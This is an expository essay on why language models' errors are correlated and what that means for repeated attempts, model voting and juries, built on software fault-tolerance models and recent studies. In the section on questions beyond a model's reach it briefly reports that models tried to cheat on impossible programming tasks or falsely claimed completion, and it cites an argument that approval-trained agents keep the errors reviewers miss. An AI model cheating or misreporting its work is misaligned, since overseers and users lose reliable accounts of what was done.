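Fortuna and Bertalanič come close to measuring these parts directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen openly available models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of 2.

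Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models. After Fortuna and Bertalanič allowed for the question and the particular run, the correlations fell to almost zero, between −0.010 and 0.032. This is the conditional independence that the formulas assume.

Together, the correlations imply that about 59% of the variation in the size of errors was common to different models, 32% was specific to individual models, and 9% changed from one attempt to the next. These shares correspond to shared difficulty, differences between models, and chance, but they are not joint failure probabilities.

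Averaging answers removes only the chance part of the error. Teams of 30 answers from one model typically had an error 1.7% smaller than that of a single answer. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than teams drawn from one of those models, but no mixture did significantly better than the most accurate model in it. Debate between the models didn't help much either. Three rounds reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the error common to a model's answers almost unchanged.

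One cause of the common error was that all 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. That tendency typically explained only 17% of the error that a model repeated on each question. Mistakes in the answer key explained little, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell whether the rest came from similar training text or from the questions themselves. Most of the models were small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest systems.

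### Do different models give the same wrong answer?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This is a narrower measure than how often both models fail on the same question.

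This leaves out how often both models are wrong. But the study also reports how often two models agree overall, and how often they agree when at least one is wrong. Combining these averages gives a rough estimate of how often two models of average accuracy from different companies both fail.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Same answer if wrong options were chosen at random | 33% | 13% |
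| Both wrong (estimated) | 16% | 41% |
| Both wrong if failures were independent (estimated) | 8% | 29% |

The same questions seem to be hard for different models. On Helm, models fail together about twice as often as they would if they were independent, and on Hugging Face about 1.4 times as often. Joint failures are more common on Hugging Face, where the questions are harder, even though the ratio is lower.

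The chance baseline for identical answers assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. If one wrong option instead attracted three quarters of the wrong answers and the other two attracted an eighth each, two models choosing independently would give the same answer 59% of the time when both were wrong, almost exactly the Helm figure. One especially tempting wrong option could therefore produce this much agreement without any special similarity between the models. Such agreement would be just as misleading to anyone who treats agreement as confirmation.

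*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same leaderboards with a baseline that allows for question difficulty. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both studies. The reanalysis used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. It applied the method to every answer option separately, to allow for tempting wrong answers as well. The remaining correlations between models were much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

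Their second experiment shows why this does not settle whether the models are alike. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared to have almost no correlation beyond what difficulty explained. Correlations among OpenAI's models emerged as they added other companies' models. The method treats a weakness as difficulty if every model in the pool has it, but as a difference between models once the pool includes some without it. In the three-part split, changing the pool likewise moves the boundary between Var(θ) and E[Varₘ(θₘ)].

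Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently detailed description of the questions can make any pattern of joint failures look independent. How much correlation is "excess" therefore depends on what the analyst attributes to difficulty. This matters less to someone checking an answer, because two models that fail together on a hard question are still both wrong. The correlation that Jo and colleagues remove is part of the risk that person faces.

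### Do models that write differently fail differently?

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for pairs of models that share fewer errors. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much a compression program could shorten one model's text by using patterns from another's. To remove similarity that came only from using the same characters, they repeated the comparison on shuffled text. They call what remains a measure of diversity in the processes that generate the text, although they computed it only from the models' outputs.

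The models also answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, Tieman and Markou counted how often both gave the same wrong answer among cases where at least one was wrong, then corrected for chance. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. After they adjusted for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (uncertainty range −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was strongest on two very difficult benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA Diamond (−0.340).

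The chance correction accounts for only part of the effect of difficulty. It estimates how likely two wrong answers are to match separately for each question, but it uses each model's overall error rate to estimate how often both will be wrong. If some questions are hard for every model, two models will be wrong together more often than this predicts. On a scale where 0 is chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most dissimilar pairs scored 0.086. Shared difficulty may account for some or all of that 0.086.

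The contrast between pairs is more informative because all the pairs faced the same questions, so common difficulty alone would not explain why some shared more errors than others of similar accuracy. The result suggests that models differ in which questions they find hard, and that these differences are slightly reflected in their ordinary writing. The association is weak, though, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a team more reliable. Without the adjustment for shuffled text, greater distance went with slightly *more* shared error, so the finding depends heavily on how they measured diversity.

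### Forecasting errors

Forecasts seem at first to show even stronger dependence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") from each forecast and correlated the models' errors. The average correlation between two models was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

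Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". By the usual formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

But this correlation can be above zero even when forecasters reason independently, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome, so zero is the wrong baseline. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons. Even well-informed forecasters are surprised together when something unlikely happens. The 0.77 therefore reflects both unpredictable events and mistakes that the models could have avoided. The human figures come from earlier research and may not be directly comparable.

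Some of the mistakes were probably avoidable. The models' Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of their forecasts, were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084. But the community could follow the news while a question was open, and the models received only the question and its background. All three models also leaned towards "yes", and averaging their forecasts does not remove a lean they share.

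### Fewer joint failures, but more dependence

Better models can fail together less often even as their failures become more correlated. Suppose that an earlier generation of models failed on 20% of attempts at routine questions, and a new generation fails on only 2%. For both generations, frontier questions make up 10% of the total, and the probability of failure on them, θ, is 0.7.

| | θ = 0.2 on routine questions | θ = 0.02 on routine questions |
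|---|---|---|
| One attempt fails | 0.25 | 0.088 |
| Two attempts both fail | 0.085 | 0.049 |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.0625 | 0.0077 |
| Ratio to independence | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Second fails, given that the first failed | 34% | 56% |

The new models are better by ordinary standards, and joint failures fall by 42%. But most of the failures they avoid are on routine questions, where a second attempt usually succeeded anyway. Frontier questions make up a larger share of the remaining failures, so a second attempt corrects a smaller share of them.

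The ratio rises because the improvement is uneven. If θ had halved on every question, joint failures would have fallen to a quarter of their previous number, leaving the ratio unchanged. If progress had come mainly on frontier questions, the ratio would have fallen. A rising ratio is therefore no reason to prefer the older models.

### How testing can make versions more alike

In this calculation the models improve without influencing each other. Improvement can also create a new kind of dependence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) showed this by adding testing to Eckhardt and Lee's model. In this version, teams write programs separately, testers run a randomly chosen set of tests on each program, and programmers remove every fault the tests reveal and add no new ones.

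Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a program fails on input x after the set of tests t, and let ζ(x) be its average over all the sets that testers might choose. If each program gets its own separately chosen set, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)², so conditional independence survives. If both programs get the same set, the result is

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Varₜ(ξ(x, t))

The variance measures how much sets of tests differ in their effect on input x. The algebra is the same as for two attempts by one model, with the shared tests in place of the shared model.

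For example, suppose a program fails on x with probability 0.4 before testing, and that half of the possible test sets would expose all the faults responsible, while the other half would expose none.

| | One program fails on x | Both programs fail on x |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Each program gets its own test set | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Both programs get the same test set | 0.2 | 0.08 |
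| Both programs get both test sets | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Sharing one set of tests still halves the probability of joint failure, but separate sets would halve it again. If the first program fails after shared testing, the tests must have missed the faults, so the second program's chance of failing is 0.4, as high as before testing. But if tests are hard to write and easy to run, Popov and Littlewood recommend running both sets on both programs, which improves each program and, under their assumptions, can't make the pair less reliable.

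The risk is greater when testers have no correct answers and look only for disagreements between the programs. Suppose two programs each fail on 1,000 inputs out of a million, including 100 on which both give the same wrong output. Testing every input this way would reveal the 900 failures that each program has alone. After programmers fixed those, each program would fail only on the 100 shared inputs, a tenth as many as before. A 1-out-of-2 system would be no more reliable than before, and the second program would no longer add anything to the first.

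Popov and Littlewood suggest that the same mathematics could describe other common influences, such as a clarification that a project manager sends to every team, or a mistaken instruction. AI developers may create a similar dependence when they use the same public benchmarks to find and correct their models' weaknesses. The models would improve on what the benchmarks cover and keep their weaknesses elsewhere. This is an inference from the software model, and none of the studies above tests it.

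### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Leaderboard results suggest that they do. On Helm questions that both models get wrong, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often than two average models do. On Hugging Face the difference is 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend among 130 models, sorted into five bands by performance. To exclude similarities between models from the same developer, the paper compares each model only with other developers' models in the same band.

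But accurate models make their mistakes on a different set of questions than less accurate ones do. As models stop failing on easier questions, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would make their errors match more often. Mistakes in the answer key would also have this effect, because two accurate models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in difficulty or for wrong answers that are nearly right.

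The trend is also less clear on a broader measure. When Kim and colleagues counted agreement on all the Hugging Face questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, neither model's accuracy had a detectable effect of its own. Agreement depended instead on whether the two models had similar accuracy. Pairs of accurate models agreed more than average, and so did pairs of inaccurate ones. On Helm, accuracy still had an effect.

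In a July 2026 study of programming problems, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The average score for shared failures, where 0 means independence, was 0.80 for GPT-OSS paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.40 for two weaker models, Claude 3.0 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that stronger models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones have in common.

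Part of the contrast may come from the way the score works, because the maximum score is lower when two programs fail different numbers of tests. With ten tests, two programs that fail the same ones score 3. If one program fails one test and the other fails that test and four more, the score is only 1, even though the better program never fails alone. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash are unequal in this way. After the initial screening, 80% of GPT-OSS's programs were fully correct, compared with 45% of Gemini's. Pairs of strong models achieved only a moderate share of the voting gain that independence would allow, which also suggests that strength alone does not make failures independent.

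The studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, where a model can be wrong in only a few ways. Nogueira and colleagues counted tests that both programs failed, whether or not their outputs matched, after excluding problems that most programs failed to solve. A strong model could therefore share few failures with a weak one on moderately difficult problems and still make the same mistakes as another strong model on the hardest questions.

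## How far is a research question like a program input?

Unlike benchmark questions, research questions usually don't come from a fixed list or have an answer key. Derivations also differ from programs in other ways. Some of these differences make the software models underestimate how much repeated attempts help, and others make them overestimate it.

The algebra needs a set of cases, a process that attempts them, and a chance of failure that varies from case to case, none of which is specific to software. Littlewood and colleagues have applied it to procedures for finding faults in a single program, where θ is the chance of missing a particular fault. Repeating one procedure brings diminishing returns, because the faults it missed the first time are mostly ones it is likely to miss again. In 2001 they planned to apply the same ideas to a practice closer to research, in which assessors develop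 two separate arguments for one critical decision.

| In the software models | In research |
|---|---|
| Version | One attempt to derive a result |
| Input | One question |
| Input profile, Q(x) | The research agenda, or how often each question comes up |
| Production process | An AI model with its instructions, tools and reading matter |
| Test oracle | Whatever settles the answer, such as a proof checker, an experiment or expert judgement |

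A *test oracle* is a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, such as Knight and Leveson's reference program. The formulas require each answer to be either right or wrong, but they hold even if nobody knows which. Without an oracle, though, nobody can measure θ directly or rely on the large gains that a perfect checker would bring.

Some research has no dependable oracle. One example is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Researchers can't safely deploy a powerful system just to see whether it does harm, so they have to judge how much indirect tests reveal. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on such tasks, and that training AI agents to win human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. In Littlewood and Miller's terms,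 the agent and the reviewer then have positively correlated difficulty functions, so treating the review as an independent check is too optimistic.

### Fresh attempts

A team builds a program once and runs it on many inputs, while an agent makes a new attempt at each question. A manager who gets an unlucky pair of programs, as in the earlier example with four possible programs, has to use that pair for every input. If the manager got a new pair for each input, good and bad luck would even out. In this respect, the models' averages describe a long series of research questions better than one software system.

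This is less true if the same AI model makes all the attempts, since its weaknesses are the same on every question. The model resembles a delivered program that sometimes gives different outputs for the same input. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) notes that the theory can allow for this by giving a program a probability of failing on an input, instead of assuming that it always fails or always succeeds. A group that always uses one model may do better or worse than the average over all the models it could have chosen.

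A research project can't run its derivations on a thousand other questions to see how often they fail together, as testers can with programs. It has one set of attempts at one important question, so luck can't average out. The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models can justify asking for a second derivation, but they can't show that two particular derivations contain different errors.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

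Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed profile, but a research agenda changes as results come in. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI systems, plans regular updates as people or machines solve them. If solved problems are removed from a list, the list becomes harder. If frontier questions grow from 10% to 30% of the workload in the two-class example, the probability that two attempts both fail rises from 4.9% to 14.7%, so a calculation based on the old profile would underestimate this risk.

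Researchers also choose questions they expect to be able to answer, which has the opposite effect, but they can't always tell which ones are answerable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a selection of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, reports that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Its own problems were chosen as the most interesting, but it warns that some may have surprisingly simple solutions.

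Earlier results also become premises for later work. If two attempts at a question make the same mistake and a group accepts the result, later attempts that rely on it are likely to fail together, even if the remaining work is routine. Treating the questions as separate inputs is then too optimistic. Later work can also expose the mistake, in which case looking only at the original attempts is too pessimistic. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They fear that in alignment research, an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

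### A derivation in 20 steps

In the models, every output is either right or wrong. A sound argument with one arithmetic slip therefore counts as wrong, even if a reader could fix it in a minute. One way to allow for partly right results is to treat each step of a derivation as an input with its own θ.

In a hypothetical derivation, two attempts follow the same 20 steps. Each attempt goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each of 19 routine steps and with probability 0.6 at the remaining step, the crux. The example assumes that an error at one step doesn't make errors elsewhere more likely.

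| | The 19 routine steps together | The crux |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt makes an error | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Both attempts make an error at the same step | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| Second attempt is wrong at a step where the first was wrong | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Comparing the two attempts step by step exposes 99% of the first attempt's routine slips, because the second attempt nearly always gets the same step right. But when the first attempt is wrong at the crux, the second is right only 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the comparison reveals a problem only if the two attempts went wrong in different ways, so it often misses the error at the crux.

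The average θ over the 20 steps is 0.0395. If every step had that difficulty, two attempts at the derivation would share 0.03 errors on average. In the example they share 0.36, about 12 times as many, and more than 99% of the shared errors are at the crux. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result applied to variation in difficulty between the steps of a single question.

Scoring whole derivations as right or wrong understates what two attempts can achieve together. A single attempt contains at least one error 67% of the time, and two attempts both contain errors 45% of the time. If somebody can recognise the right version of each step and combine them, the resulting derivation fails only when both attempts fail at the same step, which happens 36% of the time. Attempts that take different routes may have no matching steps to combine.

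Littlewood and colleagues give a rule of thumb for pairs of programs, assuming that each possible fault occurs independently of the others. An assessor can get a cautious upper limit on a pair's failure probability by multiplying an upper limit on one version's failure probability by the probability of the most likely fault. The same reasoning applies to errors in a derivation. In this example, one attempt makes 0.79 errors on average and its most likely error has probability 0.6, so two attempts can't share more than 0.47 errors on average. A second attempt helps most when no single error is likely. For instance, a derivation with 40 steps and θ = 0.02 at each would average almost the same number of errors per attempt, 0.8, but two attempts would share only 0.016 on average.

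### When the question itself is the problem

A program's specification is supposed to define the right output for every input, but a research question can be vague or can differ from what its author meant. Erdős problem 728 is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must also be at least a certain fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by a certain margin. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) points out that the published statement left out an upper limit on that margin, which made the problem trivial. If a and b both equal n, for instance, the two products are identical, and any large enough n meets the other conditions.

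Several independent attempts could all find this answer, which is correct for the question as written but useless for the intended one. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs line by line, would accept them all. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that such a program checks a proof against the encoded statement and can't establish that the encoding captures the original question. The models underestimate the risk of shared failure if θ refers to the written question and the researcher cares about the intended one.

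According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), AI first solved one version of the problem when it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that version. After participants in an online forum identified the intended version, a user named Barreto asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to it, and AI then solved that version too. Ambiguity can also make the models too pessimistic, because two attempts may disagree when each is right about a different reading. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoided this by choosing one reading of each ambiguous problem, usually the hardest.

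Other questions are clear but beyond the process that attempts them, so θ = 1 and repetition is useless. This case is hard to recognise, since even with θ = 0.99 there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. Failed attempts may also look successful. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task 29% of the time. An answer from an agent is therefore not enough to conclude that θ is below 1.

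### Difficulty changes when the process changes

θ always describes a question and a process together. *From Solvers to Research* describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures that a database listed as open, and experts then evaluated the results. They classed 13 as addressed. Five had apparently new solutions, and for the other eight the project had found existing solutions in the literature. Those eight could be very hard for an agent working from scratch and easy for one that searches the literature well.

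A better AI model also changes θ. If a new model failed at the crux of the 20-step derivation only 10% of the time, the probability that two attempts both failed there would fall from 0.36 to 0.01, and old estimates of θ would be much too high. But if the new model eliminated every routine slip and still failed at the crux 60% of the time, that probability would stay at 0.36.

Experiments with software don't show which pattern to expect. Littlewood and colleagues found that in Knight and Leveson's experiment, combining programs seemed to help more when the programs were more reliable. In NASA's experiment with motion sensors, combining programs helped less under the patterns of use in which the individual programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded there was no basis for a general rule.

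### When attempts share notes

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, nothing passes between the teams. AI agents may read the same papers, work from the same notes or see each other's drafts. Salako extended the model to allow for *common influences*, meaning anything uncertain that affects both versions. If E is a common influence, and θA(x, E) and θB(x, E) are the two difficulties once E is known, then

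P(both fail on x) = θA(x) θB(x) + Cov(θA(x, E), θB(x, E))

Here θA(x), θB(x) and the covariance are all averages over the possible values of E. Popov and Littlewood's result for shared tests is a special case.

Whether a shared influence breaks conditional independence depends on whether it is already settled. If two agents have the same training data, any blind spots it gave them are already part of θ(x), and their attempts can still be independent given the question. Shared notes that nobody has written yet can break that independence, because they may turn out to be good or misleading for both agents. Once the notes exist and an analyst takes their contents into account, θ takes a new value and the attempts can be conditionally independent again.

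Suppose there are two ways to tackle the crux of the 20-step derivation. One fails 30% of the time and the other 90%, and nobody knows which is which. An agent that picks at random fails 60% of the time, as before. The probability that two agents both fail depends on how they choose.

| Choice of approach | One attempt fails | Both attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notes send both agents the same way | 0.60 | 0.45 |
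| Each agent chooses separately | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| The second agent must take the other approach | 0.60 | 0.27 |

A model that assumes isolation underestimates the chance that both agents fail in the first row, where the covariance is 0.09, and overestimates it in the last, where the covariance is −0.09. The last arrangement requires some communication, because somebody has to know what the first agent chose. Salako and Strigini suggest the same idea for software, with managers adjusting one team's process during the project to make it as different as possible from the other's.

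Eckhardt and Lee's warning still holds when the attempts aren't isolated. If two attempts come from identical processes that respond to a common influence in the same way, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative, so the attempts fail together at least as often as the original model predicts. Salako also proves that replacing the common influence with two separate ones drawn from the same distribution never makes such a pair less reliable on average. For agents, this could mean giving each one its own notes, prepared separately but in the same way.

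Littlewood and Miller's case for mixing methods whose unmixed pairs are equally reliable also survives when common influences affect the attempts.

Removing the shared notes without replacing them can make both agents more likely to fail. Suppose agents without notes fail at the crux 60% of the time. Good notes reduce this to 30% and misleading notes raise it to 90%, but now 80% of notes are good. With shared notes, one attempt fails 42% of the time and both fail 23% of the time, compared with 36% for two agents without notes. Sharing notes makes the agents' failures more dependent, but the pair is still more reliable. Separate notes of the same quality would reduce the chance that both fail to 18%.

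Salako cites Boeing's 7J7 aircraft project, where unclear requirements led three separate teams to ask so many questions about what the software should do that Boeing considered their independence "irreparably compromised". Agents working on a vague research question may need clarification just as often. Giving them all the same answer corrects a misunderstanding they might otherwise share, but it can also spread a new one.

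Salako and Strigini give no general rule for teams that influence each other directly, as AI agents do when they debate. Whether the exchange helps depends on how much it improves each attempt and how often it spreads a mistake. Their rules also apply only to pairs in which one correct version is enough, so they don't show whether sharing notes would help or harm a majority vote.

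## Can agreement show that a hard question was answered correctly?

A research group that can't recognise a right answer may know only that two attempts gave the same answer. The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models give the chance that both attempts are wrong, but not the chance that their wrong answers match. Agreement should therefore raise the group's confidence by an amount that depends on how hard the question is and how often wrong answers to it match.

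### A formula for agreement

Suppose question x has one correct answer, and two attempts at it are conditionally independent, each failing with probability θ. The *error concentration*, c(x), is the probability that two wrong answers to x are the same. If wrong attempts divide among different answers in shares s₁, s₂, …, then c(x) = s₁² + s₂² + ⋯. It equals 1 if only one wrong answer occurs, and it is close to 0 if wrong attempts rarely match.

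Both attempts are right with probability (1 − θ)², and then they agree. Both are wrong with probability θ², and then they agree with probability c. The share of agreements that are correct is therefore

P(correct | two attempts agree) = (1 − θ)² / ((1 − θ)² + cθ²)

The table applies this to the difficulties of the two-class example, with invented values of c.

| | θ | c | Two attempts agree | Agreed answer is right |
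|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 0.02 | 0.3 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Frontier question, wrong answers concentrated | 0.7 | 0.3 | 24% | 38% |
| Frontier question, wrong answers scattered | 0.7 | 0.01 | 9% | 95% |

A single answer to a frontier question is right 30% of the time. When two attempts agree, their shared answer is right 95% of the time if wrong answers scatter, but only 38% of the time if they concentrate. When wrong answers scatter, though, two attempts at a hard question seldom agree.

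Agreement between two derivations multiplies the odds that their answer is right by (1 − θ)/(cθ), where θ is the chance that a derivation is wrong and c is the chance that two wrong derivations give the same answer. Agreement is therefore evidence against the answer if c is greater than (1 − θ)/θ. For a frontier question with θ = 0.7, that threshold is 0.43. If the question is yes-or-no, c is 1 because there is only one wrong answer, and agreement lowers the chance that the answer is right from 30% to 16%.

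Agreed answers can be accurate overall and still be unreliable on frontier questions. If c is 0.3 for every question in the two-class example, agreed answers are right 98.3% of the time overall, but only 38% of the time on frontier questions. More than 99% of the wrong agreements are on frontier questions.

### When a third matching answer makes things worse

With more than two attempts, c is no longer enough, because it also matters whether any single wrong answer is more common than the right one, as in plurality voting. The table compares two frontier questions with θ = 0.7 and similar values of c. On the first, 55% of the wrong attempts give the same answer and the rest all give different ones (c = 0.30). On the second, the wrong attempts are split evenly among three answers (c = 0.33).

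| Number of attempts, all agreeing | Right, if one error is attractive | Right, if three errors are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 36% |
| 3 | 32% | 41% |
| 5 | 22% | 54% |
| 10 | 8% | 80% |

The attractive error makes up 38.5% of attempts, more than the right answer's 30%, so the longer a run of matching answers is, the more likely those answers are to be that error. On the other question, each wrong answer makes up only 23% of attempts, so matching answers are more likely to be right as the run gets longer.

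In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) criticised earlier reliability models for treating agreement as correctness. They proved that if a program has r possible outputs and all the wrong ones are equally likely, wider agreement makes an output more trustworthy only if each version is right with probability above 1/r, which is also the threshold for plurality voting.

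### How often do wrong answers match?

When AI models choose from a short list of options, their wrong answers often match, as Kim and colleagues' rates of 42% and 60% showed. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1's most common answer to each of 46 GPQA questions with those of three Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases. Chance would have produced 27% to 38%, given how often each model picked each option. However, each comparison included only 12 to 15 such questions, and for Claude Opus 4.7 the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

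Some of this agreement comes from the test's format. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions, and for a smaller version the figure was 35%. The models were partly responding to an option's position, so a checker could expose some false agreement by reordering the options between attempts. On AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, Ding found that errors were often scattered, with no single stable wrong number.

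Agreement among one model's answers can also mislead. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was more reliable in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested three language models on 93 legal questions. When a model gave the same answer 12 times, that answer was right in 86% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

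### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the errors are shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option.

The 87% is the average share of wrong answers that went to the most common error. This measure differs from c, and random choice alone gives it a higher value. If two models choose at random among three wrong options, the top share averages 67%, because it is 100% when they match and 50% when they don't. A question that only one model missed automatically scores 100%, which would inflate the average if Manrique and colleagues included such questions. The figure still suggests that wrong answers were concentrated, but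 the 33% expected from random matching is the wrong baseline for it.

A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and nearly 10 percentage points better than the average model, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. But if the models had failed independently, a vote at their average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared failures removed more than half of the possible gain. Manrique and colleagues say that voting does not help, because the models fail together, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that shared failures make voting less helpful.

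At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Some shared errors had causes other than a mistaken belief about the law. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models had not received, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to choose more specific options over ones such as "both" or "none of the above".

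### Judges that can be wrong in only one way

Developers often use language models to judge which of two responses is better. With only two possible verdicts, any two judges that are both wrong must agree, so c is 1. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two styles of instruction. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By a standard formula for correlated measurements, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

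GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93% on 400 pairs of responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These figures imply that when two of the three agree, they are right about 95% of the time, which is only a little better than one judge's 92% and well below the 99% that independent errors would give.

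As with the leaderboard results, mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among the ten small judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs. A judge that is right 92% of the time has far fewer apparent errors, and bad labels could account for a much larger share of them.

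### A jury of four models

Results from July 2026 are much more favourable to agreement. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve every problem once without seeing each other's work. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those shared answers were right.

The jury never agreed on a wrong answer to any of 60 AIME problems, even though its most common answer was wrong on 30% of one year's problems and 57% of the next year's. The wrong answers must therefore have differed enough to prevent unanimous errors, as the formula would predict for a low c. With only 60 problems, though, the true rate of unanimous errors could still be as high as about 5%.

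Liu also used the jury to choose among 12 solutions that one model had written. On the 2024 AIME problems, the solution with the most support from the jury was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the model's own most common answer. The jury found a right solution whenever the 12 included one. Having the model score its own solutions worked worse than taking its most common answer. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different developers. This fits Liu's explanation that different models help because their errors differ more.

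Agreement was less reliable outside mathematics. Unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. The published rates imply that the jury was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, and that six of those 26 answers did not match the answer key.

Liu examined all six. Two were right answers in a format that the grading program did not recognise. In a third, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave it as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Others were clearer mistakes. In one, all four models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

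The grading may have missed other right answers. The jury's most common answer was marked right on only 37% of GPQA questions, yet one jury member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 63% of the 48 GPQA questions that Ding gave it. The jury's unanimous answers may therefore have been more reliable than the 76.9% suggests.

Anyone can take such a vote without knowing the answers, but predicting how far to trust it requires some problems with known answers. Liu predicts the vote's accuracy with a formula based on the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and the shares of the most common wrong answers. For a jury of two, those shares enter the formula as c. Liu recommends measuring these quantities on a few hundred solved problems from the same field. Across seven tests, the predicted accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the actual figure on average. The largest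 miss was on one of the hard AIME sets, where the formula predicted 53% and the jury scored 43%, although the set has only 30 problems, so the difference could be chance.

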